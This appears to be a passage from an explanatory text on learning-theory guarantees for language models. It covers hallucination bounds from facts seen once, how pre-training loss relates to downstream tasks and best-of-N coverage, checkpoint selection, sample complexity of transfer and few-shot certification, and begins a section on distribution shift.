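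We can use the training text to estimate how often a model will make errors about facts outside it. If we remove one birthday statement at random from the corpus, the chance that its subject appears in no other statement is exactly the share of statements whose subject appears only once. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so about 20% of new statements concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. The model has no evidence about these birthdays, so a guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365.

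The model could avoid the error by not guessing, but calibration can lead it to guess. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training distribution, so if people state birthdays in 90% of their replies to a certain kind of question, the model does too, even when it doesn't have the answer. Kalai and colleagues show why pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. They consider all the statements to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. If the model produced these too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up together would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

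The general proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Suppose there are K plausible false statements and G true ones. The proof classifies a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/K.

- Every false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/K. The share of false statements accepted is therefore no more than the probability that the model generates one of them.
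- If the model is calibrated, true text falls below the threshold as often as the model's own output does. That output consists of false statements and at most G true ones, each with a probability of at most 1/K.

Adding the two gives

share of falsehoods accepted + share of truths rejected ≤ model's error rate + G/K + miscalibration

The left-hand side is twice the judge's error rate on an equal mixture of true and false statements. If nothing in the training text distinguishes true statements from false ones, the judge makes many errors, so the model must often generate falsehoods.

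For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples and K is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, a 20% share seen once and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.0%. With a million examples the limit drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is vacuous. They also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of at most 20.1% in the first case, so for a large corpus the share seen once is almost exactly the best possible error rate.

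More text reduces errors on rare facts only if it repeats those facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with power-law frequencies, a constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection becomes. Removing duplicates from the training text can also leave a repeated fact appearing only once. Average loss can therefore keep falling as the corpus grows, while errors on rare facts stay as common as before.

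The result is narrower than the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests. Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the claim that such errors are inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes them, though it is not calibrated to ordinary text. Post-training can move a model toward this behaviour, and OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that post-training made it less calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors on benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

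Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear several times, such as the titles of well-known papers, or on facts that follow rules, such as sums. Models make both kinds of error, so the bound can't fully explain why models make errors. The bound also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but real text contains many, which could make the true error rate higher.

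Kalai and Vempala's bound may also be a poor guide to actual error rates. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version becomes vacuous when the corpus is large compared with the number of unseen statements, unless one also assumes that the unseen statements have sufficiently regular probabilities. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treated the bound as an equation for predicting the error rates of trained models, and found that the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The paper therefore relies only on the qualitative relationship between errors, facts seen once and calibration. A developer can use the share of facts seen once to identify subjects on which a model is likely to be unreliable, but not to forecast its error rate on them.

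## Checking that a low pre-training loss carries over to a task

A model with a low pre-training loss predicts text well on average. A developer who wants to use it for a downstream task, such as sorting reviews or solving equations, has to show that the low loss helps with that task.

### From predicting words to classifying text

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gave the first theorem connecting pre-training loss to performance on a task. It treats text classification as sentence completion. For example, to find out whether a film review is positive, we can add "This movie is" to the end and look at the model's probabilities for the next word. "Good" should be more likely after a positive review, and "boring" after a negative one. A linear classifier multiplies the probability of each word in the vocabulary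 by a weight for that word and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the review positive.

The theorem covers tasks that such a classifier could solve if it had the true next-word probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in size, achieves an average classification loss of at most τ. One suitable loss is the hinge loss, which is zero when the total is at least 1 on the correct side and rises steadily as the total falls short. Its average is never lower than the error rate. If the telling words together have a probability of 10%, the weights must be at least 10 for the total to reach 1. A good prompt makes those words more likely, so smaller weights are enough.

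For a natural task, the best linear classifier on the model's own probabilities satisfies

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here ε is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible, per token. If the task's texts make up a thousandth of the pre-training distribution, γ is 0.001. The proof has three steps:

1. Replacing the true probabilities with the model's changes the classifier's total for each text. The hinge loss changes by no more than the total does, so the extra loss is at most the root mean square of these changes.
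2. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between two distributions add up to at most √(2 × KL divergence). With weights of at most B, the squared change for one text is therefore at most 2B² times the model's excess loss on that text.
3. Averaged over the whole pre-training distribution, this is 2B²ε. In the worst case, all the excess loss falls on the task's texts, which multiplies the average there by 1/γ.

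The bound is much too loose to certify a real model. With B equal to 10, an excess loss of 0.1 nats adds 4.5 to τ even if γ is 1, whereas a classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of only 1. Reducing the added term to 0.1 would require an excess loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ if γ is 0.001. The factor 1/γ is probably larger than necessary, and Saunshi and colleagues prove a tighter bound for models whose errors are spread evenly over different kinds of text.

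Their experiments support the idea of sentence completion more than they support the numbers in the bound. A linear classifier using a small GPT-2's probabilities for at most 30 relevant words judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews with 82.6% accuracy, or 85.4% with a prompt. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 91.4% without a prompt and 92.3% with one. But a linear classifier on the model's internal features reached 87.5% without fine-tuning or a prompt, and the theory does not fully explain why these features work better than the probabilities.

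The theorem also shows only that a good classifier exists, and a developer still has to find it from a limited number of labelled examples. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) separates the classifier's error into a part due to pre-training and a part due to the small labelled sample. It also proves that words used in similar contexts get similar internal representations, but with an error term of √(ε/p), where ε is the prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer word. For a word that makes up one token in a million, ε would have to be well below a millionth of a nat for the bound to be informative. Low average loss therefore guarantees little about rare words or rare facts.

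### Models with the same loss and different results

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with equal pre-training loss do equally well on downstream tasks, as they would if loss alone determined how useful a model was. They used artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. One language came from a random grammar. Its downstream tasks were to identify hidden grammatical symbols at particular positions in a sentence's structure, using a linear classifier on the model's features.

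They trained one transformer normally and another of the same design with an extra objective intended to damage its features without raising its loss. They also considered an imaginary model whose features are simply the true probabilities:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the damaging objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
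| True probabilities as features | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The imaginary model has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy, which is consistent with Saunshi and colleagues' theorem. If a linear classifier does badly even with the true probabilities, τ is large for these tasks and the theorem guarantees little about them. The normally trained transformer must be succeeding through something other than the sentence completion the theorem describes. The theorem also allows the two trained models to differ, because even with B and γ equal to 1, their small excess losses would add about 0.13 and 0.14 to τ.

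Task accuracy can differ between models with similar pre-training loss even when no model has been deliberately made worse. On the same language, larger models were up to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones at almost the same loss. Accuracy also kept improving with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters shift slightly. Even at the lowest possible loss, random batches of text keep shifting the parameters, because text is never fully predictable. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this noise moves a model towards flatter parameter settings with the same loss. In one comparison, the normally trained model was more than twice as flat as the damaged one and 5.5 points more accurate. Their proof that flatness leads to useful features covers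 only a toy language of matching brackets, and for the other languages they show only a correlation.

### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

Many users now want a language model to write whole answers, and they can let it try more than once. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt and a checker returns the best one. For a programming problem, the checker might run each program against tests. With a perfect checker, the method succeeds whenever at least one of the N answers is right.

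Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the quantity to watch is the coverage profile:

Cov_N = Pr[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a random prompt, y is a response drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the model. The coverage profile is the probability that y, given x, is at least N times as likely under π as under π̂. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the model rarely gives y a much lower probability than π does.

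Suppose a question has one right answer, which has a probability of 50% under the data distribution and 0.1% under the model, a ratio of 500. Best-of-N finds the answer 9.5% of the time with 100 tries, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000, so the model is useful for this question only if thousands of tries are practical.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N to work. Their result compares the model with any other way of answering the same prompts, which replaces π in the definition of coverage. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M ln(1/ε), the success rate of best-of-N is at most Cov_M + ε below that of the alternative. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires about 920 tries.

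Poor coverage can also make best-of-N fail. For example, a task's right answers could be exactly the responses that the model makes at least 2N times less likely than the alternative does. Each try then succeeds with at most 1/(2N) of the alternative's success probability, so N tries succeed at most half as often as the alternative. The shortfall is therefore at least half of Cov_2N. This proves that poor coverage hurts performance on some task, although it may not on others.

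The pre-training text must contain good answers, because perfect coverage of a data distribution that never gives a right answer does not guarantee any success on the task. If the distribution gives a right answer only 10% of the time, a coverage failure of ε at level N/10 can become a failure rate of about 10ε on the task.

### What the loss implies about the number of tries

A developer cannot measure coverage directly but can measure cross-entropy, so it is natural to look for a bound that connects them. Write r for the ratio π(y|x)/π̂(y|x). The KL divergence for whole responses is the average of ln r over responses from the data. Over the same responses, the average of 1/r is at most 1, because multiplying π by 1/r gives the model's probabilities. It follows that

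KL ≥ average of (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

The expression in brackets is never negative, and it increases with r once r exceeds 1. Whenever r is at least N, it is therefore more than ln N − 1, which equals ln(N/e). This happens with probability Cov_N, so for any N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

To bring the failure rate down to ε by this route, the number of tries must be about exp(KL/ε).

Suppose the excess loss is only 0.01 nats per token and each response has 1,000 tokens. The KL divergence for a whole response is then 10 nats. For a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives e^100 tries, or about 3 × 10^43, which is too large to be useful. For responses of 100 tokens, it gives about 22,000. The number of tries grows exponentially with response length, even though the loss per token is the same.

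The formula is so pessimistic because models with the same KL divergence can perform very differently. Suppose one model makes every response in the data e^10, or about 22,000, times too unlikely, while another matches the data perfectly on 99% of prompts but makes the responses to the other 1% e^1000 times too unlikely. Both have a divergence of 10 nats. If the responses in the data are the right answers, the first model needs about 66,000 tries for a 95% chance of answering any given prompt correctly. The second needs one try on 99% of prompts and has no realistic chance on the rest.

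No training method can always avoid a large KL divergence. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with a single parameter and show that, for any method of choosing a model from it, there is a data distribution for which the divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 25%. H is the length of a response and n is the number of training responses.

### Why ordinary training can still cover the data

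Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, which is equivalent to choosing the model that gives the training data the highest probability (maximum likelihood). Chen and colleagues show that this can produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is very large.

Their simplest example has two possible responses, one of them rare. Maximum likelihood sets each response's probability to its frequency in the training data. If the rare response has a true probability of one in 2,000 and there are 1,000 training examples, there is a 61% chance that it never appears. The model then gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage failure is only 0.05%, the true probability of the missing response. If the response were common enough to appear several times, the model would estimate its probability to within about a factor of two, and coverage would be good. With probability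 at least 1 − δ, the coverage failure is therefore at most about ln(1/δ)/n for n training examples, much like the 3/n rule for a test with no failures.

A similar argument works for longer responses. Suppose a developer chooses the best-fitting of 1,000 candidate models, one of which is the true distribution. If a candidate's coverage failure at N = 100 is q, the square root of the ratio of its probability to the true probability, averaged over responses from the data, is at most 1 − 0.405q. The chance that this candidate fits n independent training responses at least as well as the truth is therefore at most (1 − 0.405q)^n, which is less than e^(−0.405qn). Multiplying this last bound by the 1,000 candidates and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 24/n. With 10,000 training responses, the chosen model's coverage failure is at most about 0.24%, with 95% confidence, regardless of how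 long the responses are.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to infinite families of models, and shows that coverage can improve further as N grows. Let K(α) be the number of representative models needed so that every model in the family is within α of a representative in the log-probability of every response. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

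Cov_N ≤ F/ln N + (ln K(c ln N) + ln(1/δ))/n

where F is the smallest possible value of ln K(α)/n + α, and c is a constant.

The term F/ln N arises because the logarithmic loss penalises a model for giving responses too little probability. Each training response that the model makes N times too unlikely adds ln N nats to its loss, compared with the true distribution. To have the best fit overall, the model must offset this with lower loss on other responses, but the amount it can gain there by chance is limited. The larger N is, the fewer such failures it can have. The other term needs only a rough grid of representatives, because a failure to cover is an error large enough to detect with one.

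This result gives a rate with unspecified constants, so a developer could not use it to put a number in a contract. It also applies to the exact best-fitting model in the family, which real training only approximates. For a simplified language model with fixed features, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can leave a coverage failure that grows with the length of the response. Rescaling each update by the size of its gradient removes this growth. They suspect that Adam, an optimiser commonly used by language-model developers, has a similar effect, but have not proved it.

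The data can also make the bound depend on response length again. In the same simplified model with unlimited parameters, the bound depends on how many tokens in a response are hard to predict. That number may be small even for a long response if most tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. But if uncertainty is spread throughout the response, the developer needs at least as many training responses as there are tokens in each response.

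### When a lower loss makes coverage worse

The theorem assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family of models, which is unrealistic for natural language. Without this assumption, maximum likelihood may select a model that is slightly better on most prompts but gives little probability to the right responses to a few others.

Chen and colleagues showed this with small transformers that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had several valid paths, but the training data used only one of them. A rule based on odd and even numbers determined the path for 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule determined it for the other 10%. The features that distinguished the two groups were too complicated for the model to learn. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage improved at first and then got worse.

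A simplified version with two possible paths shows how this can happen. One model gives each path a probability of 50%, and another gives 90% to the path that is right for most graphs:

| | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, nats | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Success with one try | 50% | 82% |
| Success with ten tries | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Selecting by loss would pick the lopsided model, which is also better for a user who wants one answer, but the even model is better for best-of-10. So no single ranking of checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) is right for every use. In the actual experiment, the KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, and coverage predicted it better for large N.

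A second experiment varied the path length from 8 to 24 intermediate steps. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length, but coverage did not change. Chen and colleagues had included a small share of graphs that the models could not learn. These graphs added more to the divergence as paths became longer, but their share of the data stayed the same.

### Choosing a checkpoint

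Chen and colleagues propose selecting checkpoints by a tournament instead of by loss. The tournament compares every pair of checkpoints on a set of held-out responses. A checkpoint's score against a rival is the share of responses to which the rival gives at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. Its overall score is its highest score against any rival, and the checkpoint with the lowest overall score wins. In the two-path example with N = 4, the even model gives 10% of the right paths five times the probability that the lopsided model does, so the lopsided model scores 10%. The lopsided model never gives a right path more than 1.8 times the probability that the even model does, so the even model scores 0 and wins.

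The tournament requires only the probabilities that the checkpoints assign to existing responses, so it works without a checker. It compares each checkpoint with the others in place of the true distribution, whose probabilities are usually unknown. In distillation, however, a model learns from a teacher model with known probabilities, so a developer can measure the model's coverage of the teacher directly.

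The tournament's guarantee holds even if the true distribution is not among the candidates, but it is loose. In one version, with N = 10,000, the winner's coverage failure at a million is at most a constant factor times the sum of the best candidate's at 100, 1%, and a term that shrinks with more held-out responses. The winner might therefore need thousands of times as many tries as the best candidate. In the graph experiment, the tournament did better than the guarantee suggests and picked checkpoints with higher best-of-N success than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

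Coverage is also a stricter test than many tasks need. It compares the probabilities of complete responses, but a user may only need the right number, whatever reasoning leads to it. A model can give low probability to the solutions in the data and still solve the problem another way. Current forms of reinforcement learning can fail when coverage is poor, but Chen and colleagues say that nobody knows the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed.

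Evidence from larger models supports checking several checkpoints. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested snapshots of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus. One test shows the model example sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then asks for a sum whose answer is 8. A model that follows the pattern instead of working out the sum answers 4. The OLMo3 model with 32 billion parameters got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pre-training loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable throughout.

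These differences can persist after further training. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick a strong checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, they tested resistance to attacks in which someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pre-training checkpoint.

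Wen and colleagues chose extreme checkpoints, so typical neighbouring checkpoints may differ less. They also found that a checkpoint's results on one data set usually did not predict its results on another well, although the correlation was higher for larger models. A developer therefore has good reason to give several checkpoints the same post-training and test each on the intended task, although this takes far more compute than comparing their losses. With the usual correction for testing several versions, 1,000 fresh questions give a margin of 5.5 percentage points for 20 checkpoints at 95% confidence.

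## Estimating how many examples a new task needs after pre-training

Developers usually adapt a pre-trained checkpoint to a new task with labelled examples, which can be expensive because someone has to write or check every label. Theories of transfer learning estimate how many labels pre-training saves by dividing what a model needs to learn into the part it can learn from other tasks and the part it must learn from the new one.

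### A shared representation and a small head

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, divide a model into a representation and a head. The representation turns an input into a list of features, and all tasks share it. The head turns the features into an answer, and each task has its own. Pre-training learns the representation from t tasks with n labelled examples each. The developer then keeps the representation fixed and fits a new head to m examples of the new task. Up to constants and logarithms, the error on the new task exceeds the lowest possible by at most

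(1/ν) × √( (C(H) + t × C(F)) / nt ) + √( C(F) / m )

C(H) is the complexity of the representation, and C(F) is the complexity of a single head. For simple models, each is roughly the number of parameters in that part. The pre-training term shrinks as the total number of pre-training examples, nt, grows. The new-task term depends only on the head and the new examples.

Suppose the representation has a complexity of a million and the head 100, and the developer allows 0.1 for each term. Ignoring constants, the new task needs 100/0.01 = 10,000 examples. Training the whole model on the new task alone would take about 25 million examples for the same total of 0.2.

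The remaining quantity, ν, is the task diversity, which measures how well the pre-training tasks cover the features that a new task might need. With the best possible head fitted to each task, if replacing the true representation with a flawed one raises the average loss on the pre-training tasks by a, it raises the loss on the new task by at most a/ν.

For example, suppose there are two features and each of 1,000 pre-training tasks uses one of them. If the tasks divide evenly, a representation that garbles one feature hurts performance on half of them, so ν is about 0.5. Keeping the pre-training term at 0.1 requires 440 million examples in total. If only ten tasks use the second feature, ν is about 0.01, and the total rises to 1.1 trillion. If no task uses it, ν is zero and there is no guarantee for a new task that does.

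An earlier general bound, published by Maurer and colleagues in 2016, improved only with the number of tasks, not with the number of examples per task. Tripuraneni and colleagues get a better bound by assuming that the tasks are diverse and that their inputs all come from the same distribution. They also assume that some representation and heads within the chosen families are exactly right. A developer can't check whether a real model's pre-training was diverse in this sense, because the definition of diversity depends on the true representation, which is unknown. The constants are also large, with a factor of 4,096 in one step of the proof, so the formula is better for comparing two plans than for setting a labelling budget.

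### Pre-training without labels

Language models learn from unlabelled text, so a theory based on labelled tasks doesn't cover them directly. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) proves a similar bound for a general class of methods that first fit a statistical model to unlabelled data. With M unlabelled and m labelled examples, the excess error is at most about √(C(H)/M) + √(C(F)/m). Earlier results, such as Saunshi and colleagues', bounded a task's loss in terms of the pre-training loss, but did not show that learning a task after pre-training takes fewer labels than ordinary supervised learning.

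This result assumes that the unlabelled data is informative about the task, which roughly means that any representation that fits the data well must also be good for the task. If a developer pre-trains an image model on black-and-white photographs, representations that treat colour very differently can fit the data equally well. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

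### When better pre-training makes each label worth more

In both bounds, more pre-training reduces only one of the two terms. Once that term is negligible, the bounds imply that a better pre-trained model does not further reduce the number of labelled examples needed. In experiments, however, larger pre-trained models have needed fewer examples for fine-tuning.

Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, try to explain why more pre-training reduces the number of labelled examples a new task needs. They write the usual error bound as M^(−α) + m^(−β), where M is the amount of pre-training, m is the number of labelled examples for the new task, and β doesn't depend on the quality of pre-training. Their own bound is m^(−β + c), where c shrinks towards zero as M grows. If β is 0.5 and c is 0.2, halving this bound takes about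 ten times as many labels. If more pre-training reduces c to 0.05, it takes fewer than five times as many.

In a procedure called caulking, named after the filling of gaps, the developer cuts the pre-trained model in two, keeps both pieces fixed and trains a small adapter between them. For example, a model that has learned to recognise beds in photographs might now have to recognise them in clip art. If the clip art features are a rotated and shifted version of the photograph features, the adapter only has to learn the rotation and the shift, which takes far fewer examples than learning what a bed looks like.

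Fukuchi and colleagues' theorem assumes that the adapter needed for the new task becomes simpler as pre-training data increase. They do not prove that this holds for pre-training on text or images, but their experiments support it. When they tested image networks and added vision to language models, larger pre-trained models worked with shallower adapters. The theorem covers a single inserted adapter, so it does not directly apply to LoRA, which changes many layers.

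Pre-training can also fail to help. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning*, compare learning a function directly with learning two maps, one that converts new inputs into the pre-trained model's inputs and one that converts its outputs into new answers. For inputs with d dimensions, where d is at least 3, the error bounds fall as follows:

- Direct learning: m^(−p/(2p + d)), where p is the smoothness of the function to be learned.
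- Transfer: m^(−(α + 1)/(2α + d)), where α is the smoothness of the input distributions.

With ten dimensions and p and α both equal to 1, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples with direct learning and 64 times as many with transfer. If the function is much smoother, with p equal to 4, direct learning needs only about 23 times as many and has a better rate than transfer. The transfer result assumes that the two maps placed around the pre-trained model can reproduce the right answers exactly. Cao and colleagues cite other work showing that, without suitable information about how the tasks are related, transfer may be no better than learning from the new task alone.

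### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Theorists often study this in-context learning through linear regression. Each prompt contains several inputs with their answers, and the model must predict the answer for one more input. Every answer is a weighted sum of the input's d coordinates, and the weights define the task.

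A model could do well in pre-training by memorising the weights of every pre-training task and selecting the set that fits the prompt. On a new task, it would use the closest memorised set. If the weights are random and have d coordinates, halving the distance to the closest set takes about 2^d times as many pre-training tasks, which is 256 times as many for eight coordinates and about 10^30 times as many for 100. A model that has instead learned the general method of regression can solve any new task from d examples if the answers contain no noise.

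A model can do well on familiar tasks whether or not it can solve new ones, so a guarantee for new tasks has to be based on the number of pre-training tasks, not the number of prompts. Prompts from the same task aren't independent samples for this purpose, just as tokens from the same document aren't. If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the formula from the bank's harder case gives the number of tasks needed. If pre-training only chooses among 1,000 versions of a regression method, about 530 tasks are enough to estimate every version's loss to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For a transformer with a million 16-bit parameters, the formula gives a worst-case figure of about 550 million tasks, though the transformer might start solving new tasks after far fewer.

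More specialised theory uses the structure of regression. According to Fukuchi and colleagues, Bai and colleagues proved a bound of the familiar form M^(−α) + m^(−β) in 2023 for transformers that perform linear regression in context. It therefore shares the limitation that more pre-training does not change how quickly the error falls with further examples.

Nobody can count the independent tasks in a collection of web text, so developers can't use these results to work out how many examples to put in a prompt. They can find that number with a held-out test, as long as the test questions don't also appear in the prompt.

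### Choosing an adapter from a fixed list

If labels are scarce, a developer would like to use all of them both to adapt the model and to certify it. Rezk, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Model Diffusion for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, do this by turning adaptation into a choice from a list, like the bank's choice of a rule:

1. Train a small adapter for each of thousands of earlier tasks.
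2. Train a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to produce new adapters resembling these.
3. Generate a list of adapters before looking at the new task's labels.
4. Choose the adapter with the fewest errors on those labels.

The penalty is the usual margin for testing K versions of a model on the same m examples, √(ln(K/δ)/(2m)). For 20,000 adapters and 80 labelled examples, it is 28 percentage points at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

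Rezk and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Each task was to sort images into five classes with 16 labelled examples per class, and each adapter was a learned prompt of 1,024 numbers. A compression bound for ordinary fine-tuning of the same prompt was at least 255%, even in the best case of one bit per number.

A held-out test is a fairer comparison. The developer could fine-tune on half of the 80 labels and test on the other half, where Hoeffding's margin is 19 points at 95% confidence. The last column below adds this margin to the error that Rezk and colleagues measured after ordinary fine-tuning with eight examples per class:

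| Data set | True error of chosen adapter | Median certified error | Typical bound from fine-tuning on 40 labels and testing on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 11.6% | 36% | 30% |
| Textures | 18.5% | 42% | 34% |
| Aircraft | 38.6% | 61% | 57% |
| Flowers | 15.1% | 40% | 25% |

The held-out test gives a better guarantee on all four data sets. At 99% confidence it would still be better on three, and the figure for aircraft would rise to 62%. *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, the version of the paper listed for ICML 2026, therefore wrongly claims that no existing method can guarantee the accuracy of a modern model adapted from a few examples.

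The formulas show why the test does so well. Choosing from K candidates using all the labels has a smaller penalty than testing on half the labels only if K is less than 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence. With more candidates, this method can give a better guarantee than the test only if training on half the labels makes the model considerably worse. On the bird data, halving the labels raised the error of ordinary fine-tuning by only about half a percentage point.

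Sometimes the developer may not need to adapt the model. Rezk and colleagues computed a certified error of 30% for unadapted CLIP on the birds, which is also lower than the adapted model's 36%. Their figure of 43% for flowers looks too high, because adding Hoeffding's margin for 80 labels to the average error of 18.9% gives about 33%, which is again lower than the adapted model's certified error.

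Flan-T5, a Google language model, was also adapted to individual users. The median certified error for tagging films was 80%, while the true error was 36%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave no useful compression bound for any user. The method's guarantees improve with more labels. In a test on a different collection of bird photographs, the certified error was six percentage points above the measured error with 128 examples per class.

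### Merging models with a few weights

Another way to keep the penalty small is to learn very few numbers. Model merging takes several networks that other people have fine-tuned, multiplies the parameters of each by a weight, and adds the results. Only these weights depend on the new task's labels.

*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (Kim, Gouk and colleagues, 2025) applies a PAC-Bayes bound to the merging weights. It centres one bell curve on equal weights for all the models before seeing the labels, and another on the learned weights after training. If seven weights each move by 0.2 and both curves have a variance of 0.05, the KL divergence is 7 × 0.04/0.1 = 2.8 nats. With 100 labels and 95% confidence, the paper's simplest bound then adds about 23 percentage points to the training error, regardless of how many parameters the networks have. The guarantee covers a model that draws its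 merging weights at random from the second curve for each prediction. The paper also gives somewhat looser bounds for fixed weights.

With 100 labels per task, they merged versions of CLIP fine-tuned on other image collections, and versions of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | True error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, handwritten digits | 14.9% | 34.5% |
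| CLIP, house numbers | 34.0% | 54.1% |
| CLIP, satellite images | 34.1% | 61.3% |
| CLIP, traffic signs | 64.5% | 77.6% |
| Mistral-7B, adjective order (Hyperbaton) | 23.9% | 35.7% |
| Mistral-7B, plausible sports sentences | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Mistral-7B, sarcasm (Snarks) | 39.2% | 60.3% |

Merging worked on five of the eight image collections, and the main results include only tasks on which it worked. Kim and colleagues also count any error bound below 100% as non-vacuous. The sarcasm task has two choices, so random guessing has an error of 50%, and a certified error of 60.3% doesn't guarantee better performance than guessing.

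For some tasks, the unmerged model would have a better guarantee than the merged one under a plain test bound. Without merging, Mistral-7B got 21 of the 100 adjective-order questions wrong. A plain test bound would guarantee an error of at most 34.6% at 97.5% confidence, the level implied by the paper's figures. The paper gives a bound of 40.2% because its PAC-Bayes formula includes an extra term that a fixed model doesn't need. The plain bound would also give the unmerged model the better guarantee on the sports sentences. On the sarcasm task, however, merging cut the true error from 64.1% to 39.2%, which is a good reason to merge even without a useful guarantee.

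For merged CLIP models, Kim and colleagues used half the labels to choose the centre of the first bell curve and the other half to adjust the weights and compute the bound. This usually gave a better guarantee than merging the models with half the labels and testing on the rest. With a few thousand labels, the certified error was within five percentage points of the training error on all five image collections. A developer with that many labels could also reserve 1,000 for a test with a margin of 3.9 percentage points.

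### Following every possible training run

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) certifies the training procedure instead of limiting which models it can choose. It builds on algorithmic stability. If replacing any one training example barely changes a model's loss on other inputs, the model's expected generalisation gap is small.

Abstract gradient training measures stability by tracking a range of values for each parameter instead of a single value. At every training step, the range contains every value the parameter could have reached if up to k training examples had been different. Running a validation example through the network with these ranges gives upper and lower bounds on its loss. Replacing up to k training examples can change that loss by at most the difference between the bounds.

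A guarantee for the whole distribution must also cover training sets very unlike the observed one. For each number of replacements k, the method multiplies the possible change in loss by e^(−βk), and it takes the largest result. With n training examples and β = 1/√n, about 3.9 times this largest value bounds the expected gap at 95% confidence. The validation sample adds a small extra chance of failure.

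For their language-model experiment, they trained a small classifier to detect hate speech on Twitter, using fixed features from Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They used 500 examples each for training, validation and testing. They also tested odd and even handwritten digits, photographs of animals and vehicles, and an artificial data set. Across these experiments, they report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other methods that are always valid. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper, because the ranges widen at each layer.

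The main guarantee covers the average gap over all the training sets a developer might have drawn, so the gap for the actual model could be larger. A version for the actual model multiplies the largest possible change in loss over all training sets by about 56 when there are 500 training examples. By contrast, testing the finished classifier on the 500 validation examples would show, with 95% confidence, that its true error rate is at most 5.5 percentage points above the measured rate. Abstract gradient training is more useful against tampering with the training data, because it can bound how far a given number of altered examples could change the model.

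## Bounding the error when the data change

The guarantees for a new task still assume that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. If the data change afterwards, the bound needs an extra term, whose size depends on what the developer assumes about how the two distributions are related.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans. It may miss the signs of COVID-19 because its training scans contained none.

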